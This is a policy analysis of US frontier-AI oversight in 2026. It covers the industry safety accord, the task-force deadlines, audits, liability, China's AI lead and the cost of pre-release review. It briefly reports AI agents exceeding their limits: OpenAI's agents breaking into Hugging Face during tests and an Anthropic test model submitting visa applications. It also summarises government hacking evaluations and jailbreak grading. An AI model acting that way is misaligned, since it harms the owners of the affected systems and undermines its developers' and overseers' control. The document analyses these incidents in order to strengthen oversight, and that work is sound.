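Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both build their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so much of the market is outside the agreement.

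Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the industry's safety terms. According to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he began thinking about them at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, about a week before they were signed.

The companies promised to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough authority. They said they would make sure models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's break-ins. Independent auditors are to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. An independent board committee at each company is to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

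These promises do not affect when a company may release a model or require it to show its models to the government. A company that breaks them faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. The text leaves room for stricter rules by referring vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

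The accord may still be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that claims to have safety controls it lacks. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force Trump set up soon after the accord, said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). But a deception case needs a definite promise, and the companies made few of them.

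On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Emails the newspaper obtained showed executives pressing for faster testing. This is awkward for an agreement that relies on companies to supervise themselves, because OpenAI had employees who saw the danger and the people above them did not act. A board committee could help if safety staff can go to it directly. If it sees only management's reports, an executive who ignored a warning can also leave it out.

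### The task force and its 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and he has told federal agencies to use it. He did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). One of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Clayton said it is also meant to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the interests of Americans come first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

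Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term. His three vice chairs are Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and used to help run a large venture capital firm; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Two of the four, Clayton and Michael, are national security officials.

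The task force acted before its first official meeting. According to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. This prompted what *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described as the task force's first "action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning sounded like one from a regulator, but no federal rule told the companies how soon they had to report or what counted as adequate.

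At a meeting on October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a group on carrying out the accord. Kupor runs a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson runs one on law enforcement and responsibility. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

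They did commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks will lead it. He knows the industry well, but he has spent much of the year arguing that federal review is unnecessary, so the study will persuade sceptics only if he publishes enough evidence for them to check his conclusions.

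#### Incident reports

Michael's committee has the job closest to regulation. It is to create ways for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The bills in Congress would require much the same reports by law. Michael doubts the need for new rules, but most of the proposed ones would depend on the kind of system his committee is building.

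He will have to settle the questions that the bills' drafters faced. Testers and users often find jailbreaks, and most of these do little harm, so a system that collects all of them would make the few that matter hard to find. The scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could help with this. But if companies decide for themselves what is serious, they may overlook another message board like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May. Avoiding that requires a definition of "serious" that covers near misses.

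#### The December deadlines

On December 3 officials met the six signatories and put dates on their promises. This timetable was the task force's most concrete result by early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can halt a test or a release |
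| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | When the controls themselves must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What follows if the committee does not meet |

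The White House said the controls stop models from reaching into digital systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies also agreed to produce cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of the year, and that missing a date carries no clear penalty.

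The companies have little time, and the task force's term ends less than two weeks after the January deadline. Unless Trump extends the term or gives the work to a permanent agency, the task force will disband before most audits could be finished, and no one will be specifically responsible for asking about the results.

Audits also require independent standards and oversight of the auditors. In finance, an auditor checks accounts against standards that the company did not write. When auditors failed to expose the frauds at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s, Congress created a separate body to inspect the auditors. The AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and each will apparently set its own minimum standards. If those standards are weak, an audit confirming that a company follows them will tell the public very little. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would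 address part of this problem.

#### A self-regulatory body

Officials have also considered an industry body that would regulate its own members. The obvious model is FINRA, which regulates American brokers and is stricter than the term "self-regulation" suggests. Most brokerage firms have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. This is probably why Sacks attacked the idea in August as a Trojan horse.

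The existing arrangement is much looser. According to Faisal, the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A single channel is convenient for officials, who would otherwise deal with the lawyers of six companies separately. But it could also let the companies agree beforehand on what to tell the government, and a small developer outside the group has no equivalent channel.

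Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, is one of the better critics of self-regulation by AI companies. In *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), he accepts that the slow, detailed regulation of the industrial era would not suit AI. But he does not want AI developers to make their own rules, as the big internet platforms did for years. He proposes a specialist agency that identifies risks, has the industry help draft codes of conduct, and then enforces them. Like his plan, the accord uses the companies' expertise, but it lacks the agency and the enforcement.

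### Where the officials disagree

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, though neither leads the task force. Cairncross, who joined them in pushing for the June review, now has a leading role in carrying out the accord.

Michael and Sacks fear that oversight would slow American developers and reduce their number. Michael has a particular reason to care about competition, because the Pentagon learned from its dispute with Anthropic how hard it is to replace one of a handful of suppliers. If rules drove out smaller developers, the armed forces could fare worse in the next such dispute.

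Kupor is somewhere between the two groups, because he dislikes fixed rules but favours outside audits and reports to boards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick doesn't fit on a scale from less to more regulation, because he has declared no plan for regular oversight, yet in June he imposed the harshest control any developer has faced.

The officials all accept that the government may stop a dangerous model. They disagree about whether it should learn of the danger through a regular process or rely on companies to report it voluntarily. This disagreement exists within both the military and the civilian departments, so job title is a poor guide to an official's position.

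### Rules that go out of date

Plenty of evidence supports Kupor's complaint about static rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had made less than two years earlier. Zero Energy, the British test network, was compromised much sooner than the testers expected. A law that named particular tests in 2024 would have been useless by 2026, and companies might still have been spending money to comply with it.

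Wheeler responds that the law should set lasting duties and leave the details to an agency that can change them. A duty to tell the government within 72 hours of losing control of a model does not depend on how the model works, and neither does a duty to let a tester examine it. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach, but it sets a computing threshold that officials may never lower, which is the kind of mistake Kupor has in mind.

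Kupor could reply that agencies are slow too. They normally publish a draft rule, take comments and then defend the final version in court, which can take years. This is a real weakness in Wheeler's plan and a reason to keep the binding part of any law short, but it doesn't support having no law, as the accord shows. Its signatories still have not said which critical areas their controls will cover, so their promise is too vague to go out of date but also too vague for a company to break.

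### Developers who ask for rules

Michael, Sacks and Vance suspect that developers who ask for rules want to protect their own position, and the September call for a slowdown fits that suspicion. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and the leaders had a lot to lose. Anthropic was preparing to go public and hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

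This may not explain everything. Musk endorsed the call although his company was behind the leaders, and a company that expects to stay ahead loses revenue by waiting. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers include even remote dangers in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, but it was not written to promote the company.

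Whatever the developers' motives, officials can judge the rules by whom they burden. Chen reports that critics worry the largest companies would naturally end up writing the safety rules, while smaller ones struggled with the cost of compliance. A flat licensing fee or a long approval process would burden smaller companies in this way. The FRONTIER Act would do closer to the reverse, because its heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. People outside the industry want rules too. A bipartisan coalition of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress for safety and transparency laws that do not shield the leading companies from competition.

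The argument from capture also applies to the alternative these officials prefer. One chief executive drafted the accord, and an industry group will carry the messages. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended the September lunch, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove that he received anything in return. But Congress debates bills in public, so rivals and critics can object to a clause that favours one company. They had no such chance with the accord, which took a week to write.

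### Liability instead of approval

Sacks would rather have the law punish companies that cause harm than have officials approve models in advance. This has real advantages. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows its own models better than any official does. Nobody has to predict which dangers will matter, because courts judge harm after it happens, and companies can release models without waiting for approval.

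Kupor's faith in audits and board reports depends on similar reasoning. Once a board committee receives a report that a company's controls are failing, shareholders may sue directors who do nothing and executives who told investors that the controls worked. This threat is strongest for publicly traded companies. OpenAI has said it will delay its share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions". The delay may be prudent, but it also postpones some of the legal discipline Kupor relies on.

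The Hugging Face break-in has become an early test of liability. Besides the suit that California brought in November, OpenAI faces a class action in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs say the company violated California's computer fraud law and cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously. Duball reports that they cite the state's frontier AI transparency law for the second argument. The case thus relies partly on a regulation, which gives the court a standard that older law may not supply. Anthropic told investors that it too could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Liability guides a company's behaviour poorly when the company cannot predict it.

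Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has the best answer to Sacks. He told NPR that reducing the risks would take regulation and a change in the race between developers, whose costs the public bears, as well as strong liability. Liability alone would not be enough, because courts can only make a company pay up to what it owns, and a sufficiently bad accident would cost more than that. Victims also have to know what happened before they can sue, so nobody in Australia could have sued over the Medicare breach during the months when the country did not know about it.

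Liability works worst in national security. If a foreign intelligence service used an American model to copy military plans, the government would not want to prove the loss in open court, and damages would not make the plans secret again. A security official who likes Sacks's argument should therefore support at least a duty to report incidents, because without one the courts would lack the facts they need to punish anybody.

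### Michael's case for cooperation under threat

In his October interview, Michael argued that the government needs no new regulator because companies cooperate when they know what will happen if they don't. His main example was the June export order.

He is right that the threat changed behaviour, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests. Threats also cost the government nothing while companies behave, and they do not require a large staff of inspectors.

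But the threat did little about dangers that officials had not seen. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in began less than four weeks after the export order. Developers had learned from the order that they could lose a dangerous product, but these tests did not involve a product. The Medicare breach happened in June, when the threat was newest. OpenAI may not have known about the breach at the time, which would strengthen the case for checking what companies can detect.

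Punishment can also discourage companies from reporting flaws. If managers expect officials to switch off their best model within hours of hearing about a flaw, they have a reason to investigate quietly first. Aviation officials faced this problem decades ago, and under a US system run by NASA, pilots who promptly report their own mistakes can avoid some penalties, so that investigators hear about near misses. Michael's reporting system will need similar protection for companies that report flaws, and a stated penalty for those that don't. Both are easier to trust if they are written into law than if an official promises them.

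Michael's precedent, the old limits on encryption exports, is less encouraging than he suggests. The limits did restrain companies, as he says, and in the 1990s American companies had to weaken the encryption in much of the software they sold abroad. But the limits also left a flaw in American systems. Ordinary software kept supporting the weak versions after the government lifted most of the limits around 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using them.

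Who makes the threat also matters. Michael asked people to count on this administration, but a developer can reasonably ask what the next one will do. An official who trusts Trump with that discretion has to be willing to leave it to a Democratic president.

### The cryptography disclosure

Voluntary cooperation produced its most impressive result in December. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

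Cryptography keeps bank transfers, passwords and government messages secret. A weakness in a cryptographic method can affect every system that uses it, while an ordinary software flaw affects only one program. An attacker can also store encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to decrypt them. For that reason, governments had already begun moving to post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say their findings do not affect the newer American standards, and both have moved up their switch to the first half of 2027.

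The government could prepare before the announcement. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The next day, according to The Jerusalem Post, officials and the accord's signatories repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and new. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

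No law required the companies to do any of this. Two competitors gave the government secrets that any spy agency would value highly, kept the methods to themselves and published a single statement. Sacks and Michael can fairly say that a licensing office would not have done better. An ordinary pre-deployment review might well have done worse, because the models were unreleased and the review would not yet have begun.

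But the companies had good reasons to cooperate. They depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, and the discovery showed off their models without requiring them to withdraw a product or admit a mistake. A company that reports losing control of its agents, by contrast, may face lawsuits, lost customers and an export order. OpenAI's record in May and June is better evidence of what happens in that situation, and it is much less reassuring.

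It is also unclear who else knows about these weaknesses. If two companies found them independently, a third could too, perhaps one in China or one that has signed no agreement. Under voluntary cooperation, officials learn only about the discoveries of developers that cooperate. The public account also does not show how long Anthropic and OpenAI waited before they told the government.

The National Security Agency's work in both attack and defence makes this harder, because knowing about a weakness in widely used cryptography is useful for both. In this case it warned at least the defenders of the most sensitive networks. A statute could require officials to decide within a fixed time how to warn everyone else, and to tell Congress if they chose to wait.

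A duty to report discoveries of this kind would have placed almost no burden on Anthropic and OpenAI, because they did what it would have required. It would matter more for a company that hesitated to report. A legal deadline might bring lawyers into conversations that engineers now have freely, or lead companies to send alarming reports before anyone had checked the mathematics. A law could allow for these risks by accepting a short confidential warning first and the full technical account later.

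## What a review costs in time, and the lead over China

Officials who oppose anything firmer than voluntary cooperation usually cite China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump's answer to the chief executives who wanted to slow down in September: "Whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

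Both men were rejecting a general slowdown, which would cause a much longer delay than a review before release. David Sacks seemed willing to accept some delay. That same week, he wrote that he supported companies slowing down if their unreleased models frightened them enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A pause delays the country equally whether a company chooses it or an official orders it, so in that post he was objecting to who decides. The claim that reviews would lose the race is a separate one, which depends on how long the lead is and how much of it a review would use up.

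### Estimates of the American lead

In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Moriarty. A month earlier, the Commerce Department's testing centre had measured the gap carefully and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The centre's staff gave American and Chinese models the same tasks from nine benchmarks, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then used a statistical method from school testing, in which each AI model is a student and each task an exam question. The method assigns every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible. The chance that a model solves a task is

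p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task exactly as difficult as the model is able. DeepSeek's model came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months before. On the centre's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good.

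DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The company had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to its list in advance and included two that were not public. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model did equally well on one set of competition mathematics problems. But on the hacking challenges, which should matter more to security officials, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32%.

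By July the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. That implies a lag of about six months overall and about four months in hacking.

Then Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in one test of front-end coding, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

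The lead in hacking had not disappeared, though. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network where a complete takeover took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models 28.5. But Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network in British tests, so by that rough milestone China was only about three months behind.

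#### Percentages and rankings

Some widely quoted figures for the lead are percentages, which are hard to convert into time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March. The figure compares ratings from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a ByteDance model had 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models.

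China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was about 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Chinese state-owned newspaper also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months.

Rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's list in July but ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late October Artificial Analysis revised its tests, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more non-public questions. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先*, a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that the change moved the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from fourth to 12th. It scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The commentary,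 written by someone who runs an AI business, calls the revision partly justified, on the grounds that complex coding, long independent work and hard scientific problems now reveal more about a model's core ability than knowledge questions do.

The lag also depends on when you measure it, since it is shortest just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one. Epoch AI, a research group, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its separate figure of four months for 2026 compares the best open models with the best closed ones, regardless of country, so it is not an estimate of the American lead.

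This evidence suggests that the best released American models led China's by four to eight months in mid-2026, and that the lead was probably larger at the end of the year than in July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese developers might soon be up to nine months behind.

These estimates leave out unreleased models that companies use internally. They are also a poor guide to military use, which depends on how quickly each country's forces adopt a model and whether it works in their systems. The hacking tests are the closest public substitute. A country could be eight months ahead in models and still be behind in the weapons and software its forces use, which is why Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon its 30-day target.

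### China's own rules before launch

China already requires something close to the licensing that Sacks fears. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures require a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, officials have treated the filing as permission to launch.

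The company first tests its own model. A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which checks them and passes the case to the national office.

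The 2023 measures set no deadline for the assessment. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public at the end of August, when officials cleared the first group of services. The wait of more than five months included the time officials spent writing the rules, so it is a poor guide to how long later services waited. The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. It lists the services it has cleared but not how long each one waited.

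China's approval process covers only services offered to the public on the mainland. A developer can train a model, use it internally and offer it abroad without waiting for approval, so the process delays domestic sales much more than it delays research.

Chinese developers kept pace with the American frontier, or gained on it, during the years when these rules applied. Zhang says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged. The rules did not prevent rapid progress, but they may have slowed it. Chinese companies had advantages that American ones would not have under similar rules. They could learn from a leader's published work, and they lost few customers to OpenAI or Anthropic when a release was delayed at home, because neither company offers its services in China.

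The two countries also examine different things. The first group of risks in the Chinese standard concerns "core socialist values", including content that might undermine the state, while the American reviews concentrate on hacking. Chinese companies have released models that do little to prevent misuse by hackers. In ten tests of attack development, GLM-5.2 never refused, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, so the Chinese reviews may eventually cover hacking too. For now, China is evidence that a government can require approval before launch without stopping its developers from catching up. But its reviews are not a good example of security testing, and some American critics of licensing fear that their own government would impose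 similar political tests.

### How much of the lead a review uses

The simplest calculation divides the length of the review by the length of the lead. It gives the worst case for one model, in which every day of review shortens the lead by a day.

| Lead | Source of the estimate | Share used by 30 days | Share used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Top of Sacks's range | 11% | 33% |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 37% |
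| 6 months | Bottom of Sacks's range; CAISI on GLM-5.2 overall | 16% | 49% |
| 4 months | CAISI on GLM-5.2 in hacking | 25% | 74% |
| 2 months | DeepSeek's own test results | 49% | 148% |

Sacks had a serious point about the May draft, because its 90-day review would use up half of a six-month lead. The signed order's 30 days would use up about a sixth. Anyone who believes the lead is only two months should worry about even a short review, but Sacks doesn't think the lead is that short.

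#### Why the real loss is usually smaller

The table assumes that the developer stops work during the review. Suppose a developer leads a Chinese rival by 180 days, and each releases a new generation of models every 180 days. If the developer holds each generation back for a 30-day review but starts the next on schedule, its lead in released models drops to 150 days and stays there. If it cannot start the next generation until the last one is released, each generation takes 210 days. A rival that kept its pace would then gain 30 days per generation and catch up after six generations, or about three and a half years.

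Developers are closer to the first case, because they can use a new model in their own research while the public waits for it. TMTPost argues that this internal use may now matter more to the race than sales do. It cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mostly because the company uses AI to develop AI. A review of public releases would not affect internal use, so opponents have much better reason on these grounds to resist a rule that requires permission for it.

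The developer's own checks can also overlap with the government's. Most customers waited 13 extra days for GPT-5.6, which is 5 to 7% of a six-to-nine-month lead over China. Government users can even benefit sooner because of a review. If testers learn in the first week that a model can break into a common type of network, they can warn the Pentagon before any customer or enemy has the model.

#### Copying and chips

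A delayed release may also delay China. Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that they are doing so more widely. They cannot distill a model that nobody outside the company can access. If Chinese progress came entirely from distillation, a 30-day delay would set both countries back 30 days and leave the gap unchanged.

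Distillation is only part of the explanation, and nobody outside the companies knows how large a part. In February Anthropic said that people linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. As TMTPost points out, the claim comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details.

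In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for policy is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, researchers and data, and what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other routes. The more China depends on American sources, the less it would gain from an American delay, provided the United States also guarded those sources. They single out distillation because it may be important and relatively easy to fix.

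Access to chips probably affects the lead much more than a month of testing does. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to complain about the controls, and the forecast assumes a complete cut-off. Still, the extra six months would be six times as long as the review in Trump's order. An official who wants to protect the lead could support both the review and tighter chip controls, because the controls could delay Chinese developers by much more than the review would delay American ones.

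#### When the loss is larger

A 30-day limit on each review does not cap the total delay. If testers find a flaw on the last day, the developer needs more time to repair it and perhaps for another test, though that delay may be worthwhile. A company that sent four updates a year through separate 30-day reviews would have a model waiting for about a third of the year. Sacks made this complaint about minor updates, and an exemption for small changes would address most of it.

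While a developer waits for a review to finish, it also earns nothing from the model, learns less about how customers use it, and may have less to spend on the next one. If AI-assisted research has doubled the pace of progress, customers who wait 30 days miss as much improvement as they would once have missed in 60, so a review period that seemed short in 2024 may be rather long in 2027.

### How many models the testers could handle

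Queues could cause longer delays than the reviews themselves. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who pointed to six models that developers recently released within three months. The average number of models under review equals their arrival rate multiplied by the length of each review. If six models arrive every 90 days, an average of two will be under review at once if each review takes 30 days, and six if each takes 90.

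The government's testing centre has about 30 staff, by Martijn Rasser's count. That is enough to assign 15 people to each of two reviews, but only five to each of six. Some staff would be doing other work, such as testing Chinese models, though other agencies would also lend experts. The centre had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month. This matches Chilson's rate, but many of those evaluations may have been much narrower than a full review.

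Averages also hide the delays that build up when developers release models at the same time, as they often do to answer a competitor. Suppose all six models arrive on one day and the centre has two teams that each need 30 days per model. The first two models wait only for their own review. The next two wait an extra 30 days and the last two an extra 60, so the average delay doubles from 30 days to 60. A third team would cut the average extra wait from 30 days to 15.

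Under a voluntary framework with a firm 30-day limit, a developer could skip this queue and release its model on the planned date, even if nobody had tested it. A shortage of testers would then make reviews superficial, whereas under licensing it would delay the release. Officials who want mandatory review therefore need to hire the testers first, and those who fear delay have as much reason as anyone to support a larger budget for the centre.

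Not every model needs a full review. The June order covers only models above a threshold for hacking ability, and several of Chilson's six might have fallen below it. A quick first test could identify those models, so the teams could spend their time on the rest.

### A break-even rule

Whether a review is worth its delay depends on what it prevents. In simple terms, it pays when

q × f × H > c × d

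where *q* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw its developer missed, *f* is the chance that the review leads to a fix, *H* is the harm the fix avoids, *c* is the cost of a day's delay and *d* is the number of extra days. Dividing the left side by *c* gives the longest delay worth accepting.

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works and are not estimates of any real model:

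| Case | Chance of a flaw | Chance of a fix | Harm avoided | Cost per day | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 40% | $10 billion | $5 million | 40 days |
| Weaker testers | 5% | 10% | $10 billion | $5 million | 10 days |
| Costlier delay | 5% | 40% | $10 billion | $20 million | 10 days |
| Greater harm | 5% | 40% | $50 billion | $5 million | 200 days |

In the starting case, a review has an expected benefit of $200 million, so it is worth a 30-day delay, which costs $150 million, but not a 90-day delay, which costs $450 million.

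Two of the inputs are easy to exaggerate. The chance of a fix should exclude flaws that the developer would have repaired in time without the review. The harm avoided should exclude attacks that people could carry out equally well with another model. By Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak, blocking it avoided very little harm, counted this way. But the rule also leaves out some benefits. A review that finds a dangerous ability can help defenders prepare even if the developer changes nothing.

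#### The cost of a day

The two sides disagree most about *c*. If a delay only reduces sales, accountants can estimate the loss. Opponents of review also count any loss of the lead over China, which can outweigh everything else. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a six-month lead is worth $500 billion to the United States, or about $2.7 billion a day. If a day of review really shortened the lead by a day, the review in the starting case would stop being worthwhile in less than two hours.

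But if each review day shortened the lead by only 1% of a day, that part of the cost would fall to about $27 million a day. Lost sales would add $5 million a day, so a review could last about six days. If research continued at full speed and none of the lead were lost, the limit would return to 40 days.

Sacks's argument therefore holds only if the lead is valuable and a review would slow the development of the next model or let China catch up in some other way. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a short review has little effect of this kind, because developers continue training, use their new models internally and already spend weeks on their own tests. That evidence doesn't rule out a small effect, which would still be a serious loss if the lead is very valuable.

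An official who values the lead that highly because it could decide a war should, to be consistent, also assume a war when estimating the harm that reviews could prevent. If frontier models matter enough to decide a war, an attack that used one against American networks could cost far more than $10 billion. A serious accident can also slow research by itself, as it did when OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

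The other input that needs better evidence is the chance that a review leads to a fix. If the government published how often its reviews found serious flaws that the developers had missed, and how often the developers fixed them, Congress could estimate that chance from data instead of inventing a percentage. Officials who think the reviews achieve nothing have the most reason to want those figures published, because the figures would help show whether they are right.

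### Faster drug approval after 1992

Drug review is a measured example of the same trade-off. In the early 1990s, the FDA often took about two years to decide on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies application fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Approval times fell by roughly half over the next decade.

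In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The lowest estimate of the gain was two and a half times the upper limit for the loss.

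Both sides in the AI debate can use this study. Opponents of review can say that delay has victims too, although they are harder to see than the victims of a bad product. Each week that a model that finds software flaws is delayed also leaves some defenders without it. But the FDA became faster by hiring reviewers, and it kept its power to refuse a drug. The study compares quick reviews with slow ones, so it supports giving the testing centre more staff but does not support abolishing reviews.

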